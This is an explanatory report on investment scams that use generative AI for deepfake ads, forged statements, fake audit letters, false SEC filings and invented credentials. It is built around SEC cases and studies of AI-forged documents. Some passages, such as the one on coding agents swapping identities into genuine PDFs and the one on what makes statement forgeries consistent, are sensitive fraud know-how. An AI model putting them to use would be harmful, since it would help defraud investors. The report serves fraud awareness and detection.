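# Generative AI and Forged Track Records, Fake Audits and Synthetic Testimonials

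## How investment scams use proof

Investment fraud is the sale of investments, or of advice about investing, using false information. The sellers range from registered advisers who inflate their results to criminal groups that invent a trading platform and keep whatever customers send. All of them ask strangers to pay now for future results, and they offer proof to win trust. Most of this proof consists of track records, third-party checks and testimonials. A track record is the history of results that an adviser, fund or trading system shows to customers. Sellers often support it with account statements, which are a bank's or broker's records of holdings, trades and balances. Third-party checks include audits, in which an independent professional examines a firm's accounts or controls and signs a report on them, and verification badges, which are certificates, seals or register entries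 that present a person or firm as checked by an outsider. Testimonials are customers' stories of making money.

Sellers can now fabricate track records, audits and testimonials with generative models, AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. A synthetic testimonial is a model-generated story attributed to a customer who does not exist or never said it.

### Why buyers rely on proof

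Investors cannot test investment advice before paying for it, as they could test-drive a used car, because the returns come later. Even a good year may owe more to luck than to the adviser. Economists call this kind of service a "credence good" because customers cannot fully judge its quality even after paying for it.

It can take decades of genuine returns to distinguish an adviser's skill from luck. Suppose an adviser beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 6 points in the yearly margin. After T years, the expected average margin is (2/6) × √T standard errors above zero. Statisticians commonly require about two standard errors before they dismiss luck as the explanation, which would take 36 years.

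Customers look at a short track record, ask whether somebody independent has vouched for it, and listen to people who have already invested. These are sensible shortcuts when the evidence is real. But the evidence usually comes from the seller, as a PDF, a screenshot or a chat message, and a customer who does not check it with the bank, auditor or regulator concerned is relying only on the seller's word.

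Investment scams used forged proof long before generative AI. Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager whose fraud collapsed in December 2008, sent clients statements listing fake trades. His staff invented the trades afterwards, using historical prices to show steady returns. The accountant David Friehling, who pleaded guilty in 2009, signed audit reports on the firm without properly auditing it. The testimonials, however, were genuine, because clients who believed their statements recommended Madoff to their friends.

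### From first contact to blocked withdrawal

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), an account of fraud networks that the company had banned, divides a typical scam into three stages. The "ping" is cold outreach, the "zing" is the attempt to stir up enthusiasm or panic, and the "sting" is taking money or valuable information.

The stages fit a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, filed in December 2025. It sued three supposed crypto trading platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, and four "investment clubs" that sent them customers. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) alleges that the ping was a social media advertisement inviting viewers to join a club, which was really a WhatsApp group. Some of the ads allegedly carried deepfakes (AI-made videos of real people) of prominent financial professionals.

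Inside the group, a "professor" commented on stocks and the economy, an "assistant" handled daily questions, and both sent trading tips that they attributed to AI-generated "signals". Some members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals. These posts served as both testimonials and a track record, and the SEC believes that participants in the scheme wrote at least some of them.

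The professors and assistants then steered members to the platforms, which were promoted with claims of third-party checks. AI Wealth's professor vouched for Morocoin by saying it held "both MSB/NFA licenses". An MSB registration is a filing by a money services business with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The NFA, or National Futures Association, is the futures industry's self-regulatory body. Cirkor's website listed licences from the NFA and the SEC. Neither body had licensed any of the platforms. The MSB registrations and the companies' incorporation papers did exist, and a Berge customer-service agent sent both to some investors. Neither document showed that Berge was honest or even compliant, but a newcomer would have had trouble telling a routine filing from an approval. The SEC considered the licence claims important to victims because they made the platforms seem legitimate.

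Once a customer paid in, the same amount appeared in an account on the platform, beside real-time crypto prices and a running tally of profits and losses, but no trading took place. The clubs then promoted "security token offerings" by companies that did not exist, and likened the offerings to stock market launches. The track record on show was now the victim's own, which is harder to doubt than a stranger's. One investor bought tokens at $2, saw the price pass $16 and believed the gain was about $133,300. Another handed $50,000 in cash to a courier and believed it had become a profit of about $300,000.

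Some operators make the scam harder to recognize by paying out. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) describes how people see fake profits, perhaps withdraw a small amount, and then invest more.

Customers wired money from the day they opened an account, and some took out supposed loans to buy more tokens. When investors tried to withdraw their money, the scammers demanded fees and threatened to freeze the accounts of those who didn't pay. According to the SEC, the scheme took at least $14 million from US investors between January 2024 and January 2025. Most of the losses came from the token offerings and withdrawal fees, payments people made after seeing an account that seemed to work.

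In a newer case, the SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Ichcoin, filed in August, alleges a nearly identical scheme. According to the complaint, Instagram posts touted AI-generated returns, a "professor" taught free courses, and each student received a $500 trading credit that existed only on the screen. When the app showed a profit, the students wired their own money. One lost about $1.9 million. Another could not withdraw without first repaying a $50,000 "loan" that the platform had credited to the account. At least one investor said everything had looked legitimate because Ichcoin had presented SEC credentials to the group.

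### What generative models change

Almost nothing in these scripts depends on AI. OpenAI similarly concluded that the networks it banned in 2025 had mostly fitted its models into existing playbooks, as "a scaling and efficiency tool". AI changes what each part of a script costs to produce, and some parts already cost more than others.

Fake trading websites were already cheap before generative AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers run romance and investment scams. One former worker had heard from a team leader that a replica trading platform, including its source code, cost a little over $200. Labour was the large expense. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made first contact and built trust, working from playbooks;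 one worker recalled copying and pasting scripted dialogue. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the organisation. Language models substitute mainly for the staff who make contact and build trust.

Generative AI also lets scammers avoid sending every target the same script, which a suspicious target could search for. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), warns that scammers now use AI to produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. Similarly, a model can give every made-up adviser and satisfied customer a different biography and writing style.

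Generative AI also helps scam groups work in countries whose languages none of their staff speak. Most of the scam traffic that OpenAI saw consisted of simple tasks such as translation. Some operators also pasted a target's message into ChatGPT and asked it to reply as the fake expert, which lets them respond to doubts that a static forgery can't address.

How well this works on people is less certain. Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long trial in which 22 participants each chatted with two partners they believed were human. One was actually an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Participants trusted the agent more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. But the sample was small, and the trial tested whether the agent could build trust, not whether anyone would send it their savings.

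### AI as the tool and AI as the sales story

The Morocoin complaint involves AI in two ways. The ads used AI-generated deepfakes of professionals, and the clubs claimed, as a sales story, that an AI had produced their "signals". The second practice is called AI-washing, which means falsely claiming that a product or firm uses AI, whether or not the seller also uses AI to deceive. The distinction matters in practice because an AI company can ban a customer who generates fake experts, but it has no account to close when the advertised AI does not exist.

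The SEC's case against Rimar Capital is a clear example of AI-washing. The parties settled it in October 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024), Rimar's owner, Itai Liptz, and board member Clifford Boro raised $3.725 million from 45 investors for an adviser with a supposedly AI-driven platform for trading stocks and crypto assets. The firm had no trading application while they were raising the money.

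The track record was also false. Pitch decks advertised compound growth of 46% a year since 2015, which would have turned $10,000 into about $206,000 by the end of 2022. But the adviser was only formed in May 2020, and investors were not told that the returns belonged to separate overseas entities. The decks included three months of "actual" client returns, which appear to have come from a single account in Rimar's name.

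An accounting firm had verified those three months, but only for that one account, not for the clients' accounts. Its figures were also before fees, whereas Rimar presented them as after fees. Rimar therefore used a genuine check to support a claim that the check did not cover. Nothing the SEC describes in the case required a generative model. Rimar borrowed other people's numbers, and the AI story gave investors a reason to believe them.

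The SEC's first AI-related fraud cases came before Rimar. Pedersen, Chandrasekhar and Moody, in *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in “AI Washing” Scheme*, date them to March 2024, when the SEC charged the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions over false statements about their use of AI.

### The size of the losses

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Investment scams accounted for more than $7.9 billion of that, about half, with an average loss above $10,000. A separate FTC analysis found $2.1 billion in reported losses to scams that began on social media, about eight times the 2020 figure. Investment scams made up $1.1 billion of those losses.

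The FBI's complaint centre recorded $8.6 billion in investment losses for the same year. This total cannot be added to the FTC's, because the FTC draws its figures from a database that includes the centre's complaints.

Only the FBI has a count of AI-related complaints. It gave that label to 22,364 complaints from 2025, with losses of $893 million. Of these, 4,356 were investment complaints, with losses of $632 million. They made up about 6% of all investment complaints and 7% of the losses reported in them. Their average loss was about $145,000, compared with roughly $117,000 for other investment complaints.

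The FBI's $632 million figure for AI-enabled investment fraud is based on complaints that mention artificial intelligence, so it does not reliably measure losses to scams that used AI. A Morocoin victim who mentioned the AI "signals", or merely named the club called AI Wealth, could well be counted because AI was part of the sales pitch, even if the scammers used no model to deceive them. The figure also leaves out victims who did not mention AI because they never suspected that a model wrote the messages, and the FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Nobody knows whether the figure is too high or too low overall.

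Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, told a Senate committee in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) that the FTC does not break down investment-scam losses by whether deepfakes were involved. Neither agency's published categories record what persuaded the victim, so the share of losses that began with a forged statement, a false audit or an invented customer is unknown.

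All of these totals are also far below the actual amount of fraud. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and it estimates that fraud may have cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

Some consumer advocates infer AI's effect from the trend in losses. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America argues in *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) that scam losses exploded once generative AI became widely available, and likens the technology to kerosene on an existing fire. The FBI figures in the same testimony support this only partly. Reported losses were $3.5 billion in 2019, $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Each two-year increase was larger in dollars than the one before, but percentage growth slowed from 97% to 81% to 67%, and the fastest growth came before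 ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Losses might have levelled off without AI, so the totals alone cannot show whether it contributed.

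## Fabricated account statements and trading platforms

Court filings sometimes show which document or screen persuaded a victim, which national loss totals do not. Some sellers in these cases invent an account statement or alter a genuine one. Others send a picture of a trade or build an app that displays balances with no money behind them. Generative models help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

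### What buyers see

An invented statement looks like a page from a bank or broker, with a logo, account number and closing balance, but the account does not exist. The institution may be real, or the seller may have invented it too, so that a buyer's request for confirmation goes to the forger. A seller can also invent the trading data of a whole business. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Brothers to Each Pay SEC $741,000 in Securities Fraud Suit* (2025), the SEC accused Akshay and Dev Kamboj of using fake trading data and forged audit reports in a $16 million trading scheme. In December 2025, a federal judge entered a default judgment, a ruling against defendants who do not contest a case.

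An altered statement starts as a real file, so the typeface, layout and small print are the issuer's own, and only a name, a date or a figure is false. Someone selling a track record can change the name to claim another person's good year. A buyer who compared the listed trades with market prices would find nothing wrong, because the trades did take place.

Changing the results is harder, because the figures on a statement depend on one another. If an account opens the month at $50,000 and gains 4%, with no deposits or fees, it closes at $52,000 and starts the next month with that balance. A forger who changes the 4% to 40% must also change the closing balance to $70,000 and recalculate the balances on every later page.

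In chat groups, sellers more often send pictures, typically a screenshot of a winning position or of a trade confirmation, the notice a broker sends after carrying out an order. The picture may show a real trade or a practice account that trades pretend money, or it may be edited or AI-generated. Viewers expect screenshots to be cropped and slightly blurred, so poor quality does not alarm them. Even a genuine screenshot shows only the trade the seller chose to share.

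A working app or website is the most elaborate of these fakes. The customer sees a deposit credited and a balance rising, as allegedly happened on Morocoin, but the operator can enter any figure in the database behind the screen. The SEC (2026) announced in June that it had won a default judgment against four entities and two individuals over NanoBit, another allegedly fake crypto platform. An app's balance is hard to check because the customer has no other record, and many customers first test it when they try to withdraw.

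### SEC v. Fuller

In May 2026 the SEC sued Nathan Fuller of Cypress, Texas, the founder and sole owner of Privvy Investments. The case involves an invented statement, an altered certificate and an app with false balances, with AI as both the sales pitch and a tool for forgery. According to the complaint, Fuller raised about $12.3 million from roughly 150 investors in nine states and two foreign countries between October 2022 and April 2024.

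Fuller allegedly told investors that AI-based trading bots would earn money by arbitrage, buying a crypto asset on one trading platform and selling it for slightly more on another. Investors signed "joint venture" agreements that typically locked up their money for 30 to 45 days, and Fuller was to keep 10% of the profits. He usually promised returns of more than 40–50% over that period, and in one text message he guaranteed that investments would double in 45 days. He said the bots limited any loss to 3%.

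The arithmetic of arbitrage makes such promises sound more plausible than they are. If a bot netted 0.1% each time it traded the whole balance, it would gain 40% after about 337 trades, or roughly 11 a day for 30 days. That seems easy for a computer. In real markets, fees reduce the profit from such small price gaps, and competing traders close them.

The SEC alleges that the bots, to the extent they worked at all, contained neither AI nor any code to limit losses. Fuller spent only about $380,000, or 3% of the money raised, on crypto assets, which he bought without using bots and which made no profit. He spent at least $6.2 million on personal expenses, including a house that cost about $1 million, gambling, trading cards and a Jeep. He used about another $5.5 million of investors' money to make "Ponzi-like" payments to investors.

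Fuller created a web app where investors could look up their accounts, and he uploaded balances that included fake profits. He also emailed some investors statements for accounts supposedly held at a bank, a digital currency company and "Digital Currency Capital Group". The bank and the digital currency company held no such accounts. Fuller had invented the Group, whose name resembled that of an established crypto investment firm.

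One of these statements showed a profit of more than 334% between October 2023 and March 2024, or roughly 28% to 34% a month, depending on the exact dates. That looks ridiculous on its own, but it fell within the range that Fuller had been promising investors. A return of 40% to 50% every 45 days, reinvested for six months, comes to between 284% and 406%. Bitcoin also more than doubled over the same months, so large gains in crypto were in the news.

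The app, the emailed statements and, in some cases, actual payments looked to investors like evidence from separate sources, but Fuller controlled all of them. He also paid existing investors to bring in new ones, and some people invested after hearing only from another investor, without ever dealing with him. An investor who believed a false balance could sincerely recommend the scheme, as Madoff's clients had done.

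Fuller also reassured investors about risk. He allegedly claimed to have a money-transmitter licence from the Texas Department of Banking, a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay if he failed to) and protection from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. He had none of these. Some investors heard that "Texas Guarantors & Securities", a company Fuller had made up, insured their money.

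One insurance document did have a real original. For about two months, Privvy held a policy from the insurer biBERK with $2 million of commercial general liability cover, and the certificate showed that professional liability was excluded. Fuller allegedly changed the certificate to show $5 million of professional liability insurance and gave it to at least one investor. An investor who only looked up the insurer and the policy would have found both.

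#### The ChatGPT letter

By June 2024 investors were worried that they could not withdraw their money. Fuller invented a company called Blockchain Audit Solutions and, the SEC alleges, used ChatGPT to write a letter in its name. According to the letter, Privvy had transferred the investors' accounts to the new firm, which was auditing them. Investors would have to complete "KYC verification", an identity check, before the firm could cash out their balances and move the money to "a newly formed liquidation trust".

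The letter's claim that the accounts were under audit explained the delay while letting investors believe that their balances could still be real and that they could still receive the 334%. The mention of an audit also sounded reassuring, although auditors do not take over customers' accounts or pay out their balances.

AI mattered far more in this case as a selling point than as a forgery tool. In its complaint, the SEC attributes only the letter to a generative tool and does not say how Fuller made the statements, the app or the altered certificate. Fuller began soliciting money in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had been selling the investment for about 20 months when the letter went out. The SEC (2026) described the AI trading bots in the release announcing its charges but did not mention ChatGPT.

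The number of investors the letter reassured is unknown, but investors soon sued in a Texas state court. The court put a receiver in charge of Fuller's assets, and he filed for bankruptcy in October 2024.

#### The bankruptcy and the judgment

Fuller asked the bankruptcy court for a discharge, an order that frees a person from most debts. According to the Justice Department's *Debtor Who Led Crypto Investment Scheme Denied Bankruptcy Discharge*, its US Trustee Program, which polices the bankruptcy system, opposed the request. The program alleged that he had hidden extensive assets, failed to keep records and lied repeatedly under oath.

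A judge held Fuller in civil contempt for disobeying court orders. Fuller then admitted that he had run Privvy as a Ponzi scheme, fabricated documents to advance it, given false testimony and falsified bankruptcy papers. He did not answer the program's complaint, and on August 1, 2025 the court entered a default judgment denying the discharge. He therefore remains personally liable for his debts, including more than $12.5 million listed in his bankruptcy filings.

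The SEC's own case ended in the same way. A federal court in Texas entered a final default judgment on November 11, 2026, which the agency announced on December 4. *SEC Obtains Final Judgment Against Texas Resident Nathan Fuller* (Amyot, 2026) reports that the court ordered Fuller to give up $6,452,612 and to pay $972,912 in interest and a civil penalty of $6,452,612, about $13.9 million in total. The court also barred him from taking part in the sale of securities, except for trades on his personal account.

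Fuller did not contest the SEC's case, so it never went to trial. His admissions in the bankruptcy support the SEC's central claim that he fabricated documents, but its more specific claim that ChatGPT wrote the letter remains an allegation.

### A Cambodian network that generated trading screens

Regulators see forged documents and their victims but often not the tools used, while AI companies see how their tools are used but often not the victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on July 31, describes a network of ChatGPT users that the company had banned earlier in the year after a lead from WhatsApp. The network very likely originated in Cambodia and was probably operating in or around Poipet, a border city that press reports have linked to scam compounds.

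Its members ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers collecting fines. Some used dating profiles to build trust before suggesting an investment in crypto or gold. They also created fictitious investment experts. They used ChatGPT to produce a fake cryptocurrency trading interface and images of forged documents, including passports, legal notices and confirmations of stock purchases.

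Besides the forgeries, the network used the model to translate and write messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, promise "risk-free" investments and make promotional images. Some scammers told victims to pay a deposit or an activation fee and then send a screenshot as proof of payment.

This is more direct evidence of AI-made performance documents than anything in the Fuller complaint. A purchase confirmation can seem to prove that an expert bought the shares, or that the target's own order went through. But OpenAI could see only part of what its users did with the material they made. It does not say how many confirmations they generated, whether any image reached a victim, or whether the trading interface was a picture or a page that someone could log in to. That last distinction matters because a picture can support a story in a chat but cannot accept a deposit or display a customer's balance.

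The scammers' own communications suggested to OpenAI that the network had contacted hundreds of targets across all the types of scam. They wrote of individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses and does not know the total. Scammers may exaggerate to their bosses, and the count would not include conversations outside ChatGPT.

Generative AI probably saved little money on trading screens. A worker told Gressel and colleagues that replica platforms were already cheap, so a network that has one gains little from a generated screen. Generative AI is better suited to made-to-order confirmations, because each target needs a different name, stock and amount.

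### Why few filings name a tool

There is little court evidence that generative models produced the performance figures themselves. In the cases described so far, the SEC links generative models to Fuller's letter and to the deepfake advertisements in the Morocoin complaint, but not to the false balances.

The gap exists partly because fraudsters can type a false balance into a database without AI, and the 334% statement needed only a few numbers and a plausible layout. A letter that sounds like it came from an audit firm, by contrast, takes some skill to write, and a language model can produce one in seconds.

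It also reflects what regulators have to prove. To win a fraud case, the SEC must show that a statement was false and that the seller was at fault, but not which program produced it. A finished document rarely shows which program wrote it, so investigators usually need the seller's devices, account records or confession to find out. In the Fuller complaint, the SEC does not explain how it learned about ChatGPT. Forgers may therefore be using models far more often than the filings suggest.

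### Editing a genuine file and drawing a picture of one

Experiments can show what the tools can do, but the results depend on the kind of forgery tested. A bank's PDF statement is usually a set of instructions for drawing characters in specific fonts at specific places on the page, not a picture. Editing software can replace the characters of a name and leave the rest unchanged. The text stays sharp when a reader zooms in, and the reader can still select and copy it.

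To make a statement from scratch, an image model has to draw the logo, the columns and every digit as pixels, and nothing in the process guarantees that a column of figures will add up. The resulting image also has none of the internal structure of the bank's file, whereas an edited PDF may contain signs of the change in its structure.

#### AI agents that edit real PDFs

Coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software, can now edit account statements and other financial documents. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, started with 47 genuine PDFs that 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll providers had issued to the first author. These included bank and brokerage statements, balance confirmation letters, pay stubs and tax forms. Using an editing tool the team had built, the agents replaced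 the holder's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants.

The team accepted 134 forged files from the agents, out of a possible 141 if every original had been edited for every applicant. Each file kept the issuer's fonts, layout and page geometry.

The agents did less well at keeping identifying numbers consistent. Of the 132 forgeries that loan reviewers later assessed, 23 contradicted themselves, for instance with account numbers that ended in different digits in two parts of the same statement. Another 78 were internally consistent but contradicted other documents in the same applicant's package. The team found no contradiction in the remaining 31. So 109 of the 132 files (83%) had no mismatched identifiers when checked on their own.

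That figure matters more for investment fraud than for lending. A loan applicant submits a folder of documents that a lender can compare, while a seller of investment advice may show a stranger a single statement. Even with the folders, experienced loan reviewers raised a well-founded concern about only about one file in ten.

The experiment showed that a model can put one person's financial history under another person's name, but the agents left every amount, date and balance alone. It therefore provides no evidence about whether a model can turn a losing year into a winning one while keeping the arithmetic consistent, which is the forgery a seller of fake returns would most want. The study comes from a company that sells forgery detection and so has an interest in showing that the threat is serious. However, the team knowingly left in mismatched numbers, so a more careful forger might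 have done better.

A forger doesn't need AI to make a single edit. Millet, Valade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* that free online tools already make it trivial to change a PDF while the page on screen looks seamless. An AI agent can do the more laborious work of handling dozens of files for several invented people. The tedious part is keeping the files consistent, which is where the agents in Ren and colleagues' study made their mistakes.

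#### Image models that draw documents

Image models did much worse in a test on identity documents. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tried a range of publicly available models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana, and examined the results as a document specialist would. Some models had to create a document from a written description. In other trials they received an existing image and had to place it in a realistic photograph, replace the portrait or add a block of text.

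The documents made from descriptions had unreadable pseudo-text, and many looked too clean to be real. Several models put a bear on licences when the description mentioned California. Working from an existing image improved the layout, but errors remained. When ten models placed a template into a photograph, they smoothed away fine security patterns and deformed letters. Models that replaced a portrait also changed areas they were supposed to leave alone, and added text often differed from its surroundings in font, size or colour.

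Vinogradov concluded that the models could imitate a document's general appearance but not the marks of printing, engraving and security materials. The study was qualitative, so it has no success rate, and it did not test the images on any working verification system. Vinogradov also warned that low resolution, blur and poor lighting can hide the flaws that give a forgery away. A specialist with a sharp scan may therefore reject an image that would convince someone viewing it on a phone.

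The paper also raises doubts about how much forgers rely on AI. OnlyFake, an underground site that sold images of fake identity documents, claimed to make them with "neural networks". Vinogradov thinks it plausible that the site mainly filled in templates, with AI perhaps supplying portraits or signatures. Images from a similar service, VerifTools, carried traces of ordinary image-editing software. If OnlyFake did mainly use templates, it misled its customers about what its AI did, as Fuller allegedly misled his investors.

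These findings only partly apply to financial documents. Most of the models' failures involved identity card features such as holograms, engraved portraits and tiny printed text, which bank statements usually lack. The difficulty in forging a bank statement with an image model is getting the text and numbers right, and Vinogradov also found serious errors in those.

Image models are also changing quickly. Scam AI, the company behind Ren and colleagues' study, now publishes collections of forged receipts, financial forms and identity documents in which newer models such as GPT-Image-2 redrew part of an image. This method falls between the other two, because most of the picture still comes from the original document and the model has to redraw only a small area convincingly.

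## Invented auditors, false registrations and verification badges

People believe an auditor's letter or a licence because of who issued it, rather than because its figures look right, as they would with an account statement. Someone forging a letter or licence therefore needs few numbers but must make it appear that an outsider has checked the seller. Fuller allegedly did this by inventing an audit firm and writing its letter with ChatGPT. Other sellers have allegedly filed real forms with real regulators or used the names of living professionals. In one disputed case, an anonymous customer accuses a compliance company of writing the conclusions that licensed accountants then signed.

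### What each kind of check asserts

An audit of financial statements ends in a signed opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture under a stated set of accounting rules. In the US, the signer must be a certified public accountant (CPA) licensed by a state board. The opinion covers one entity's accounts for one period and is not a judgment of whether the entity is a good investment.

CPAs also sign SOC 2 reports, which assess how well a company's security controls are designed. A Type II report also covers how the controls worked over a period. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, sets the standards. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security specialist Jeff Brown stresses that a Type II report covers only specific controls during a limited period and was never meant to guarantee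 security. A clean SOC 2 report also doesn't rule out a company losing all its investors' money.

Registration with a regulator provides less assurance than an audit. Investment advisers register with the SEC by filing Form ADV, in which they describe their own business, offices, clients and assets. The SEC can inspect registered advisers and sue those who lie, but registration does not mean it has judged an adviser's skill. The agency does not issue certificates to advisers.

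A badge on a website is an image that refers to a record held elsewhere. Anyone can copy the image, so the badge's value depends on whether the record exists and what it covers.

Fraudsters can get around these checks by targeting the document, the issuer or the register. Forging a document in a real issuer's name is the simplest attack, and a call to the issuer will usually expose it. The SEC warns, for example, that fraudsters have impersonated registered professionals and made fake versions of the public reports about them.

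Scammers who invent the issuer can answer the verification call themselves. This trick predates generative AI. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Releases Updated List of Fake Regulators, Deceptive Firms* (2020) describes an SEC warning list with four new fake regulators, including the "New York Compliance Regulatory Board". The previous year's update had included nine.

False registrations are harder to notice because the fraudster files false information with a real regulator. Anyone who searches the register to check the claim then finds the same false information on an official page.

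### The 38 advisers

On August 27, 2026, the SEC sued 38 entities in federal court in Colorado over this kind of filing. All had presented themselves as exempt reporting advisers (ERAs), a category that lets some advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds and venture capital funds, operate without registering. ERAs must still complete parts of Form ADV and may not advise individual investors.

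According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), the entities listed Colorado addresses where they had no presence and phone numbers that were disconnected or belonged to unrelated businesses. Their ownership structures and numerical data matched or nearly matched those of many other supposed ERAs. Several connected to the SEC's filing system from IP addresses that the agency traced abroad. None produced records to support its filing when SEC lawyers asked.

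The entities also claimed that one of two independent accounting firms had audited the private funds they supposedly advised. The SEC could find neither firm in any public registry of federal or state accountancy firms. This forgery took even less work than Fuller's letter, because Form ADV asks advisers to name each private fund's auditor, and a filer can invent an audit by typing a name, without producing a report or an opinion.

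Some of the entities' websites also displayed a certificate of SEC registration. The SEC alleges that each certificate showed the entity's real file numbers, which it had received when it filed Form ADV, and falsely stated that the entity had been granted "SEC RIA permission". RIA stands for registered investment adviser, and an ERA is by definition not one.

The real numbers made the fake certificate more convincing, because an investor who typed one into the SEC's adviser search would have found an official page with the same company name. The certificate and the page seemed to confirm each other, but both depended on what the filer had entered. Only someone who knew that the SEC issues no such certificates, or that ERAs cannot take on individual clients, would have seen the problem.

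False filings can also spread beyond the regulator's website. FINTRX, a commercial directory of investment firms, has an entry titled *Future Finance Academy Ltd* for a Denver company with the same name as one of the 38. The entry lists an adviser number and the phrase "Registered since December 18, 2025". If the directory took this from an ERA filing, it misreported a notice as a registration, and an investor searching the web would have found an apparently independent source that wrongly described the company as registered.

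Some of the 38 also had familiar-sounding names, such as Abrdn Canada Limited, LinkedIn Research Institute Ltd and Robin Markets Inc. Abrdn was until recently the name of a large British fund manager, and Robin Markets may be meant to recall the trading app Robinhood. The hedge fund news service Opalesque (2026) saw the same pattern in an earlier group of six supposed advisers, one of which called itself Invesco Alpha after the asset manager Invesco.

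Neither the SEC's announcement nor its investor alert mentions the use of AI to prepare the filings, certificates or websites. In Investment Executive's *Scammers use false SEC filings to dupe investors*, SEC official Laura D'Allaird accuses the filers of "exploiting interest in emerging technologies", which refers to their sales pitch. The repeated data also looks more like a reused template than the output of a language model, which could easily have given each firm different owners and figures. Future filings made with a language model could therefore lack the repetition, which was one of the signs the SEC cited. The allegations remain unproven, and the SEC has removed the 38 filings from its website.

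#### From a filing to a sale

The SEC did not say in its August announcement how much money, if any, investors lost to the 38 entities. An earlier case shows how such a filing can be part of a scam. AI Investment Education Foundation, one of the four investment clubs in the Morocoin complaint, filed a Form ADV as an ERA on June 27, 2024, the same month its operators set it up. The SEC alleges that the foundation's WhatsApp club ran from at least July 2024 to January 2025 and steered members to the Berge platform.

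The SEC first sued the club over the form on November 13, 2025, more than 16 months after the filing and about ten months after the club had stopped operating. The fraud complaint followed in December. A false filing can therefore stay on the register after the scam that used it has ended.

The club was one of the six supposed advisers that Opalesque discussed, all of which the SEC sued in November 2025. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's summary of the cases, *SEC Charges Six Firms Impersonating as Investment Advisers* (2026), one supposed adviser's address was a jewelry store in a strip mall. Two others said they were public companies but did not appear in the SEC's database of public companies.

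Opalesque points out that the claims were easy to check, since the SEC checked them and found nothing, but doubts that many retail investors ever check such claims or know what to check them against. An investor would have had to search the right database, since a search for the adviser's name alone would have turned up its Form ADV.

Also in November 2025, a federal grand jury indicted a Hong Kong businessman, Guanhua Su, over false SEC investment adviser forms. The Justice Department's press release, *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted for Role in Filing False SEC Investment Adviser*, describes an alleged conspiracy to file the forms for at least ten shell entities. At least two of the entities were then allegedly used on social media and in WhatsApp chats to get retail investors to buy shares in a "ramp-and-dump" scheme, in which promoters push up a share price and then sell at the inflated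 price.

The DOJ's *United States v. Guanhua Su* identifies Su as managing director and marketing director of Rhino Consulting Business Service, a financial services business in Hong Kong, and places the scheme between February 2023 and March 2025. If the indictment is right, one group supplied credentials for several sham advisers. A similar arrangement could explain the matching data in the 38 filings, but the SEC has not said who prepared them.

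One of the six cases has ended in a judgment. In June 2026 a federal judge ordered AI Financial Education Foundation to pay a penalty of $1,182,254 and barred its owners and officers from filing as an ERA. According to AltsWire's *SEC Wins $1.18M Default Judgment Over Fabricated Form ADV Disclosures*, the firm never appeared in court. The SEC may struggle to collect the penalty, since the firm did not answer the agency's lawyers when they requested records.

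### Cryptoaiml

Scammers can present filings other than Form ADV as approvals. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a complaint the SEC filed on September 29, 2026, against Cryptoaiml Ltd. and Cryptoaiml Capital Foundation. The SEC alleges that the two shell entities took about $12.5 million from more than 300 US retail investors between August 2024 and March 2025, an average of at most about $42,000 each. No court has ruled on the allegations.

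Within 14 days of incorporating, the defendants allegedly filed a Form D with the SEC and registered with FinCEN as a money services business (MSB). Form D is a notice that a company is selling securities under an exemption from registration, so the SEC has not registered the offering. Cryptoaiml's website displayed the filings and called the platform "certified by the SEC as well as the MSB", although MSB is only a category of business and cannot certify anything.

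The information in the filings was allegedly false too. The Form D named a "James Peat" as executive officer, director and promoter, but the SEC says this person does not appear to exist. It also says that someone forged the notarization that was supposed to confirm Peat's identity as the signer. Neither entity did business at the addresses it gave.

The defendants also used real people's credentials. In a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community", one of them allegedly posed as the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities, using biographical details copied from the firm's website. In another group, somebody posed as an adviser connected with the brokerage Raymond James. According to the SEC, neither the professionals nor their firms were involved. An investor who looked up the president's career would have found that every detail matched, even though someone else was writing the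 messages.

Investors heard that AI-generated signals were 98% accurate and that "Citadel Securities" would bear up to 90% of their trading risk. Some sold employee stock options to fund their accounts. The accounts then allegedly followed the Morocoin pattern of invented profits and demands for payment before any withdrawal.

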